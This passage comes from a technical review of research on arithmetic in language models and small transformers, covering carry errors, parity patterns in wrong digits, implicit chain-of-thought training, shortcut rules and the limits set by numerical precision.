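Adding commas, which make the digit groups line up by place value, removed this error. Other separators, such as a hash sign, worked about as well. Separators that kept the old grouping didn't help, and neither did extra spaces, so the benefit came from the grouping and not from having more tokens.

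Singh and Strouse take such a regular error as a sign that the model uses an underlying algorithm rather than fuzzy matching with similar sums from training. The position of the wrong digit was regular, but its value varied widely, with only a slight tendency to be off by one, so the error only partly meets Brown and VanLehn's standard for a bug.

This can't fully explain the repeating pattern in GPT-5's results. When two random operands have the same length, their sum is one digit longer about 60% of the time, whether or not that length is a multiple of three. So the short last token must also cause some errors.

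### Which carries go wrong

Outside that one situation, GPT-3.5 made few errors. Almost all were off by one, and nearly all of these were in the last digit of a token, where a carry arrives from the next group. The number of carries in a sum made no clear difference to accuracy.

Baeumel and colleagues used five sets of 100 three-digit sums to test the idea that models look only one column ahead. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B behaved as this idea predicts. They often got the first digit wrong in the two sets where the tens digits add up to 9. In one of these sets the ones digits produce a carry, as in 246 + 155 = 401, and in the other they don't, as in 256 + 142 = 398. The models did well on the other three sets, including the one where the tens column always produces a carry of its own.

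The rule matches overall accuracy less closely than the researchers report. They calculate that a model using it would get 97.4% of first digits right, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they measured. But they treat all 19 possible totals of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. With random digits, a total of 9 comes up 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction to 95%. Gemma scored 97.1% and 98.0%, so it must sometimes resolve a carry that the rule leaves to chance.

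Dalton also found a pattern that the rule doesn't explain. Olmo-3 was least accurate, at 66% to 74%, on sums that look as if they will produce a long chain of carries but don't. It scored 97% to 100% on sums where a carry runs through every column. These figures combine direct answers with worked solutions, and the real chains may have been regular enough for the model to recognise.

Models also get borderline carries wrong when they write out their work. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) examines errors that two small models made in four-digit multiplication. These included wrong carries where a column adds up to 9 or 10, single wrong digits, and pairs of adjacent wrong digits.

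### Are carry errors independent?

Bie and colleagues tested whether errors on close carries follow the independent-error formula, where p is the chance of getting each carry wrong. They used sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits, and left out answers with other kinds of error. For each model, they chose p to match its error rate on these sums, then counted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake.

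If the model has an independent chance p of getting each close carry wrong, the chance that it gets exactly i of them right before its first mistake is p(1 − p)ⁱ. If p is 5%, the model gets 46% of sums with fifteen close carries right. It makes its first mistake at the first close carry in 5% of these sums and at the fifteenth in 2.4%.

The observed counts were often close to this prediction, with Gemma 3 27B's the closest. Several models were less likely than predicted to fail at the last close carry, which is consistent with their higher accuracy on the lowest digits.

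The prediction is built to match the overall error rate, so the test is whether it also matches where the first mistake falls. First mistakes would come later than predicted if models gradually lost track of a long number, and earlier if a model handled some sums soundly and others badly. The results give little support to either idea.

These results don't show that every close carry is equally hard. According to *The Shape of Addition*, the risk of error depends on how near the carry potential is to a whole number, but with random digits it averages out to about the same in most positions. All the sums also had the same number of close carries, so the test can't show whether p stays the same as numbers get longer.

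### First, last and middle digits of a product

In 2024, Gambardella and colleagues found that Llama 2 and Mistral-7B were better at predicting the first digit of a product than the last, although the last should be the easiest because it depends only on the last digits of the operands. They ran each problem many times with random parts of the network switched off and recorded how much probability the model gave to the correct digit. For five-digit operands, Llama 2-13B gave the correct first digit an average probability of 0.86 and the correct last digit 0.13. Mistral's figures were 0.99 and 0.22.

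The researchers suggest that the models round the numbers, which would explain why they predict the first digit well, but not why they predict the last one so poorly. When the researchers supplied all the earlier digits of the correct answer, the probability of the correct last digit rose to 0.43 in Llama and 0.55 in Mistral. Those digits shouldn't matter, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the numbers being multiplied. For example, 592 × 392 = 232,064 ends in 4 because 2 × 2 = 4.

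Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, found that the last digit of a product can be easy for a model to get right. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 6,480 to 64,800 products of three- to five-digit numbers, without written steps. Accuracy was above 95% for the first and last digits, even with the smallest training set, but fell to about 10% in the middle of the longer products.

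One proposed explanation for these errors is the number of operand digits a model needs to predict each digit of the answer. For 4,386 × 2,757, the last digit of the answer depends on two operand digits, the 6 and the 7. The tens digit depends on four, the hundreds digit on six, and the exact value of any higher digit can depend on all eight.

The leading digits of the operands narrow down the first digits of the product but don't fully determine them. If two four-digit operands start with 4 and 2, their product is between 8 and 15 million, so it could start with 8, 9 or 1. If they start with 43 and 27, the product is between 11.6 and 12.3 million, which fixes the first digit but not the second. No small set of operand digits narrows down the middle digits of the product in this way.

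Deng and colleagues call these rules shortcuts, and argue that models first learn the ones that need the fewest digits, then the ones that need more. To support this, they calculate how accurately the best rule using a given number of operand digits predicts each digit of the answer. These accuracies also form a U-shape across the answer's digits.

The match is good evidence that middle digits are harder because they depend on more of the input, but weaker evidence that the models never learn an algorithm. A network partway through learning long multiplication could also get the middle digits wrong, since they have the most products to add and the largest carries. The order of learning is partly a prediction, because the experiments compare training sets of different sizes, while the paper describes what should happen as a single model trains.

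The two findings about last digits are compatible, because calculating a last digit is a different task from determining when to write it. A product of two three-digit numbers can have five or six digits, so a model writing from the left has to track its position in the answer. In the sixth position of the answer to 592 × 392, Llama 2's most common output was the marker that ends the text, as if the number were already complete. Supplying the first five digits shows how much of the answer has been written, which may be why it helped.

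Deng and colleagues trained their models on thousands of products in a fixed format, with a space between digits, so the models could learn what belongs in each position. Llama 2 and Mistral had only two solved examples in the prompt. Training on many examples must matter too, because Llama 2-13B gave the correct last digit of five-digit products a probability of only 0.43 even when it was given all the other digits.

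### Wrong digits with the right parity

In October 2026, Bolton and colleagues reported testing five small models on 16,991 multiplication problems, looking most closely at Qwen3.5-2B. Its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average, so they were usually about the right size. For comparison, a model that got the first two digits of a product near 2,500 right and picked the other two at random would be off by about 33 on average, or 1.3%.

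The model got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times. In 92.7% of those cases, the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one (both even or both odd). Random errors would preserve parity 44.4% of the time, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the right one.

In the ones column, 89.8% of wrong digits had the right parity, compared with 79.1% expected by chance. The chance rate is high because three quarters of products are even and the model tends to give even endings. In the two highest columns, the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands, 64% and 85% of wrong digits respectively were off by one, which always changes the parity. A wrong carry could cause these errors, though only the largest products have these columns.

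The effect varies a lot between models.

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity (%) | Products right, rounded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7 | 56 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9 | 50 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2 | 25 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0 | 29 |

Llama and Gemma are at chance. Single-digit tokens aren't enough to produce the effect, since Gemma also has them and putting spaces between the digits didn't produce it in Llama. Bolton and colleagues suggest the two models may be too inaccurate to show it. Accuracy isn't the whole explanation, though, because the smaller Qwen3.5 model gets more products right than the larger one but shows a much weaker effect.

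The paper interprets the pattern as a sign that the model tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit, and connects it with research that found numbers represented as waves. But a wave that repeats every two numbers gives only the parity of the last digit. The parity of the tens digit changes every ten numbers, so tracking it would take a wave that repeats every 20 or a separate representation of the tens digit.

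A memorised table could also produce the effect in the tens column. The parity of a product's tens digit depends only on the remainders when each operand is divided by 20. For 4,386 × 2,757, those are 6 and 17. Their product is 102, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 20, so the answer ends in 2 and its tens digit is even. A table of all the remainder pairs needs only 400 entries. But the researchers also report that 91% of wrong hundreds digits in products of three-digit numbers had the right parity. A table for the hundreds digit would need 40,000 entries, so memorisation is a much less plausible explanation there.

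### Why errors need internal evidence

An error pattern can rule out some methods. For example, a model that only rounded would preserve the parity of the tens digit only by chance, and one that did column addition perfectly would never miss a carry. But there are usually several remaining methods that would produce the same errors.

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When it added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had just one wrong digit. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, they say a model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834. They concluded that models probably represent a number digit by digit and not as a single quantity, since noise in a single quantity should produce mostly near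 misses.

But the answer 823 has other possible explanations. The model could have read 238 as 228, or carried 1 instead of 2 out of the ones column. It could also have got the last digit right but estimated the size badly, as GPT-2-XL did when Zhou and colleagues removed the slow waves from its MLPs. The answer 633 is more informative, because no carry into the hundreds column could make the answer that small.

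Levy and Geva therefore used simple probes to read numbers from Llama's internal activity. Probes for individual digits recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time, while a probe for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time. They then altered one digit in the representation, a change meant to turn 375 into 325, for example, and had the model add 0 to the number. The model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance, and came close about half the time.

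This is good evidence that the model uses representations of separate digits, although the low rate of exact changes suggests that it also stores the number in other ways. The experiment doesn't show that misread digits cause the wrong sums, because it changed a number that the model only had to repeat.

Wrong answers can't show whether a model used the same method on the problems it got right. Gemma-7B got about 97% of first digits right in two-number sums, so its first-digit errors come from only about 3% of the sums. A model might recall some sums, calculate others and guess only when both fail.

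No one has yet tested the parity effect inside the network. Bolton and colleagues propose training probes to see whether parity can still be read from the network's internal activity when the exact digit is lost. They also suggest swapping that activity between problems whose answers differ in parity. If the written digit changed parity after the swap, the model would be using the parity information and not merely storing it.

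## Training models to do without the steps

In this section, "shortcut" means an answer given without written steps, unless a source uses the word differently. General-purpose models rarely multiply long numbers correctly without writing out the steps, but researchers can train a network specifically to do so. If the training works, the network may have learned to do the whole calculation internally, or it may have learned a shallow rule that gives the right answer only for some numbers.

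In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) define a network as having internalised a slow procedure if new weights let it give the same answer as the procedure on every input, in less time. The network doesn't have to go through the same intermediate results, so a different exact method would also qualify, but a shallow rule would not because it fails on some inputs.

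Researchers can't check every input, but they can train networks on longer and longer operands and see whether accuracy holds up. This helps to distinguish a shortcut from a method that computes every digit. As operands get longer, a rule that finds only the first and last few digits of a product leaves more digits to guess, so it can't explain high accuracy at nine digits.

Researchers can also test a network on operands longer than any in its training. Success is strong evidence that the network has learned a general method. Failure is harder to interpret, because a network that has only written eight-digit answers may multiply four-digit numbers exactly and still be unable to produce a ninth digit.

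### Removing the steps gradually

Implicit chain of thought is a training method that starts with full written solutions and then removes the steps. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the method, training one network to predict the internal activity of another that wrote out its steps. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) used a simpler approach, deleting the steps from the training examples a few tokens at a time.

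Their example is 12 × 34. The model reads and writes every number with the ones digit first, so the steps 48 + 360 appear as 8 4 + 0 6 3, and the answer 408 as 8 0 4.

| Stage | Steps the model has to write | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

At each stage, the model has to reach the same answer with a little less written working. The real solutions are longer, with 46 tokens of steps for four-digit operands and 246 for nine-digit ones. The researchers removed eight tokens in each pass through the training data. These are the results, in percent, for GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model with 12 layers.

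| Digits per operand | Written steps | Ordinary training, no steps | Implicit chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 29 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 1 | 95 |
| 7 | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| 9 | 100 | 0 | 99 |

Multiplying two nine-digit numbers by the column method takes 81 digit products, and the trained network got 99% of the answers right without writing any of them. A rule that gives only the first and last digits of an answer could not reach this accuracy. The network was also about 11 times as fast as the version that wrote out the steps. However, Deng, Choi and Shieber trained and tested a separate network for each length of number, so the results don't show that a network trained on four-digit numbers can multiply longer ones.

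At 11 digits, the method could no longer train GPT-2 Small to skip every step, but a version that kept some steps was over 70% accurate and four times as fast as writing out the full solution.

The training is also fragile. Removing 16 tokens per pass instead of eight made it fail on seven-digit operands. Removing steps from the end worked much worse than removing them from the beginning. The researchers suspect this is because the last steps depend on the earlier ones, and the network has only a few positions between the remaining steps and the answer to work out the missing ones.

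### Why ordinary training misses the middle digits

Bai and colleagues used implicit chain of thought to study why ordinary training fails. They trained small networks from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, again written with the lowest digit first.

| Training | Layers | Exact accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, answers only | 2 | about 1% |
| Ordinary, answers only | 12 | about 1% |
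| Implicit chain of thought | 2 | 100% |
| Answers plus running sums | 2 | 99% |

The two-layer network with ordinary training still got about 81% of individual digits right. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one almost immediately, and the hundreds digit later, but it never learned the four in between. The 12-layer network got stuck in the same way.

Each of those digits depends on many pairs of operand digits. In 4,386 × 2,757, the thousands digit of the answer depends on ten digit products, four in its own column and six in lower columns that affect it through carries. The highest digit is easier because the operands' leading digits mostly determine it.

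Getting some of these products right helps very little, which probably explains why training stalls. Suppose the network has the carry and three of the four products in the thousands column. With random digits, the missing product is most likely to end in 0, but this happens only 27% of the time, so the network can get the thousands digit right at most 27% of the time. With two products missing, the best possible accuracy falls below 15%, compared with 10% for a blind guess. Ordinary training adjusts the network in whatever direction improves its answers, and here the answers barely improve until the network gets nearly all of these values right.

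The running-sum objective provides guidance along the way. At each digit, the network also has to predict the column's total, including the carry coming in. That total determines both the digit and the outgoing carry. The quantity that training minimises is

loss = answer loss + λ × (average squared error in the predicted totals),

where λ sets how much the totals count. A simple linear readout makes the predictions from inside the network, so the network never writes the totals down.

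Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training fails because it doesn't lead the network to connect distant digits. Their fix supports this, but not conclusively, because the extra objective also provides the correct intermediate results. The fix could work for that reason rather than because it encourages the network to use more digits.

### How the successful network stores and retrieves products

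The hundreds digit of 4,386 × 2,757 shows how the network trained with implicit chain of thought works. That digit depends on three products in its own column (3 × 7, 8 × 5 and 6 × 7) and on three more that reach it through the carry.

The network reads the operands as 6 8 3 4 and 7 5 7 2, and its first layer stores pairs of digits at different positions in the text:

- at the second operand's ones digit, it stores 3 and 7;
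- at the second operand's hundreds digit, one attention head stores 8 and 5, and another stores 6 and 7;
- at the answer's ones digit, it stores 8 and 7, and 6 and 5, which the carry depends on.

Just before the network outputs the hundreds digit, attention heads in the second layer attend to these positions and collect all five pairs. The remaining pair, the operands' two ones digits, has only a small effect on the hundreds digit, and the researchers are not certain how the network obtains it.

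An attention head can't multiply two digits. It can only blend their representations, giving

αA + (1 − α)B,

where A and B represent the two digits and α is the share of attention on the first. If one digit gets more attention than the other, the blends form clusters, one for each value of the favoured digit, with the other digit setting the position within the cluster. Later parts of the network can therefore recognise the pair 3 and 7 and treat it as 21.

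Two measurements support this account. A linear probe recovered the column totals much more accurately from this network than from the one with ordinary training. When the researchers changed a single operand digit, the scores for the middle digits of the answer changed as they should in this network but not in the ordinarily trained one. The network trained on running sums developed a similar pattern of storage and retrieval.

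### Does it have to be this hard?

Models can learn to get some four-digit products right through ordinary training. GPT-2 Small got 29% right when trained on ten times as many examples as Bai and colleagues used, and Deng, Choi and Shieber cite a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% on four-digit numbers and 90% on five-digit ones.

The layout of the digits can also affect whether a model learns to multiply. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer network on a million four-digit products with no written steps. It got 1% right in the usual format and 89% with a space between digits. Two repeats with spaces reached 80% and 78%, while the usual format had only one run. The spaces contain no intermediate results, so these are still direct answers, but each space gives the network an extra forward pass.

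The network again learned the outer digits first and the middle ones last. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that networks learning to multiply a 50-digit number by a single digit similarly learned the answer from both ends at once.

Satariyan and colleagues found that the space before each digit holds information about the carry, arranged around a ring. To test whether the network uses this information, they paired problems whose thousands columns nearly always had the same sum of digit products but had carries of 5 and 10. They then copied the activity at the space before the thousands digit from one problem to the other. When they did this after the fifth of the six layers, the network produced the digit implied by the copied carry in 84% of cases. The copied activity might represent the column's whole total and not just the carry, because the paired problems had matching sums.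 Dalton's attempts to change a carry inside Olmo-3 mostly failed, so a small network trained for the task seems to keep its carries in a more accessible form.

The researchers suggest that the space helps because the network can use that position to work out the next digit without also representing the previous one. They haven't yet tested this against other explanations, such as the extra passes.

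Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication doesn't require connections between distant digits, since each step of the school method involves only neighbouring ones. Wei built a tiny network with 321 parameters that repeatedly applies one local rule to a grid of binary digits. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, it multiplied 4,096-bit numbers (about 1,230 decimal digits) without an error in the test sample.

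This is the clearest success on longer operands in this research, but the network applied its rule 4,106 times to multiply the longest numbers, rather than answering directly in a few layers. It learned from examples of correct single steps. The grid also starts with every product of two bits filled in, so the network only has to line them up, add them and carry. Transformers, the kind of network that language models use, learned the single steps perfectly from the same grid, but their accuracy fell to 0% when they had to repeat the steps on larger grids. Wei's result suggests that distant connections become necessary when a network has to finish in a fixed number of layers, which is compatible with the findings of Bai and colleagues.

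### Learning to write fewer steps

A model can also learn to skip some steps and keep others. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, trained two small open models on 2,885 sums of numbers with up to three digits, solved one column at a time. They added some hand-made solutions with steps merged or left out. Then, in each of five rounds, they asked the models to solve the training problems in one or two fewer steps, added the correct solutions to the full ones and trained again.

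The models in the final test were trained on the resulting mixture and chose how many steps to use. The table gives accuracy in percent, along with the average number of steps when both operands were long.

| Model | Training | Up to 3 digits | One operand of 4–7 digits | Both operands of 4–7 digits | Steps, both long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Full steps only | 100.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
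| | After five rounds | 99.2 | 14.0 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | Full steps only | 99.9 | 35.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| | After five rounds | 99.9 | 46.6 | 15.0 | 2.6 |

Skipping steps barely reduced accuracy on short numbers and raised it on longer ones. Llama's accuracy on longer numbers stayed at zero after extra training on the full solutions, so extra training doesn't explain the gain. Liu, Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned something useful rather than a biased rule.

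The models did improve, but they still failed on at least 85% of sums with two long operands. Even the versions trained on full steps had not learned a column method that extends to new lengths. Adding two numbers with at least four digits takes at least four column steps, and Llama's solutions averaged 3.7 steps, so it must often have left columns out. After five rounds, the models more often added several columns in a single step, and got more of those steps right. They had become better at adding short blocks of digits directly without internalising long addition.

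Something similar can happen in models that aren't trained to skip steps. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained an 86-million-parameter model on written solutions with operands of up to three digits. The model learned the order of the steps first, while still getting many of the small calculations wrong. As those calculations improved, its accuracy rose from under 10% to about 60%. The researchers compare this to mental arithmetic, though the model still wrote out the longer procedure.

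### A rule that fails on subtraction

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) use "shortcut" to mean a shallow rule. They trained a 12-layer network to answer chains of small additions and subtractions, such as a = 1 + 2, b = 9 − a, c = b + 4, without writing out the steps. The numbers stay small because the network works with remainders after division by 23, so problems get longer only by having more steps.

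When the equations always came in the order of the calculation, the network learned to do the steps internally. It was trained on problems with up to five steps and solved 100% of new problems of those lengths, 99% of problems with six steps and nearly 90% with seven. The researchers traced the intermediate results through the network and found that each one formed at the end of its equation, then fed into the next equation at a deeper layer.

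When the equations were shuffled, another network learned a rule that ignores the intermediate results and adds up the numbers, each with the sign in front of it. This works for b = a − 9, but not for b = 9 − a. In the example above, c is 9 − 3 + 4 = 10, but the rule gives 1 + 2 + 9 + 4 = 16. On shuffled five-step problems, the network was right 90% of the time when no variable was subtracted, 9% when one was and 3% when two were.

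The network that had learned the steps was almost unaffected by these subtractions, even on seven-step problems, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop. When GPT-4o answered three-step problems directly, such subtractions also lowered its accuracy, from nearly 100% to about 30%. Lin and colleagues conclude that large models probably rely on the same kind of rule. That is plausible, but they examined only the models' answers, and a model using another method could also have trouble subtracting a variable.

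Training that removes steps gradually can also make a network generalize less well, even if it stays accurate on familiar problems. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks to keep a running total that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, and then gradually removed the written totals. The networks continued to do well on sequences like those in training, but their accuracy on sequences with an unusual mix of inputs fell as the researchers removed more of the steps.

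### How a few layers can replace many columns

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, use "shortcut" in another sense, to mean an exact solution that needs far fewer layers than the original procedure has steps. They study procedures that read an input one item at a time and store only which of a fixed number of states they are in. Adding two numbers is an example, because only the carry has to be kept from one column to the next.

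A network can work out the carries in an addition without going through the columns one at a time. A column's own digits determine whether it sends a carry, unless they add up to 9, in which case the column sends a carry only if it receives one. The network can classify all the columns at once and then combine neighbours into pairs. If the higher column of a pair passes on what comes in, the pair does whatever the lower column does. Otherwise, the pair does whatever the higher column does. Pairs combine into fours and fours into eights in the same way, so eight columns take three rounds and 1,024 columns take ten. Liu, Ash and colleagues prove that, for any procedure with a fixed number of states, the number of layers never has to grow faster than the number of rounds does here.

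For many procedures, including this one, the number of layers doesn't have to grow. An attention head can find the carry into a column by attending to the nearest lower column whose digits don't add up to 9, because that column determines the carry. In 44,444 + 55,556, for example, the ones column determines every carry.

This theorem doesn't directly cover multiplication, where the carries get larger as the operands get longer and the number of states isn't fixed.

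### The limits of numerical precision

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) cover multiplication in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*. They ask how wide a network with a fixed number of layers must be to write the correct answer directly, at two levels of precision. At low precision, each number inside the network has a fixed number of bits, however long the problem is. At standard precision, the number of bits grows slowly, with the logarithm of the problem's length.

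| Task | Width needed, standard precision | Width needed, low precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two n-digit numbers | constant | grows as n² |
| Adding many numbers | constant | grows faster than any power of n |
| Multiplying two n-digit numbers | grows as n² | grows faster than any power of n |

The difference comes from adding up many terms. With 16-digit operands, the digit products in the middle column can total 16 × 81 = 1,296, but a four-bit number has only 16 possible values. The network can spread the total over many neurons, but the proof shows that with a fixed number of layers, the number of neurons needed becomes impractical as the operands get longer.

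Exact direct answers are possible under these results. At standard precision, a fixed number of layers is enough for sums of any length, and for products if the network is wide enough. A low-precision network with a fixed number of layers and a practical width cannot multiply correctly at every length, but the results don't establish the length at which it must start failing. They also don't apply to a model that writes out its steps, since each step gives it another pass through its layers.

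Feng and colleagues trained small networks at 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Both kinds added 32-digit numbers with over 94% accuracy. In multiplication, the 16-bit networks did much worse, starting at three-digit numbers for three-layer networks and four-digit numbers for five-layer networks. These results agree with the theory but don't test it directly, because the theorems concern what a network could represent as operands get longer. Lower precision may also make training less effective.

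### Why training may not find a solution that exists

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show how to find them. Training starts from random or general-purpose weights and makes many small changes, each of which has to improve the results slightly. If no small change helps, training can miss an exact solution that would fit easily in the network. For example, the two-layer network of Bai and colleagues could represent four-digit multiplication, as implicit chain of thought showed, but ordinary training never found the weights to do it.

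The parity problem shows this most clearly. A network is given a string of 0s and 1s and must determine whether the number of 1s at certain hidden positions is odd. Knowing all but one of the positions doesn't help, because the last one can always change the answer. With ten hidden positions among 100, there are about 17 trillion possible combinations, and nothing indicates when a guess is nearly right.

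Written steps can provide that signal by giving the parity of a few positions at a time. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network can learn the task this way and then do without the steps. The number of examples it needs grows only as a power of the string's length, and training takes four stages for 16 hidden positions. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified one-layer network when the written steps are removed one at a time.

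Multiplication is only partly like this. A network that lacks one digit product can still do better than chance, and ordinary training can succeed with a helpful format. The proofs explain how temporary steps can affect the final network, but because of these differences, they don't show that multiplication is hard to learn directly.

Training may not find an exact solution every time, even when it can find one. Liu, Ash and colleagues trained shallow networks on 19 step-by-step procedures with sequences of 100 items. On every procedure, the best of 20 runs got over 99% accuracy, but the training was unstable, and some runs lost accuracy as training continued. The networks also did much worse on sequences longer than those in training. In the parity task, they seemed to count the 1s and then decide whether the count was odd, which fails on counts they rarely saw in training. Networks trained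 to write out each state, with more attention to recent items, stayed accurate on longer sequences.

Deng, Choi and Shieber used implicit chain of thought to train GPT-2 Small twice on nine-digit multiplication, changing only the random seed. Only one run learned to multiply without steps, so a single failed run is weak evidence that a network can't learn to do so.
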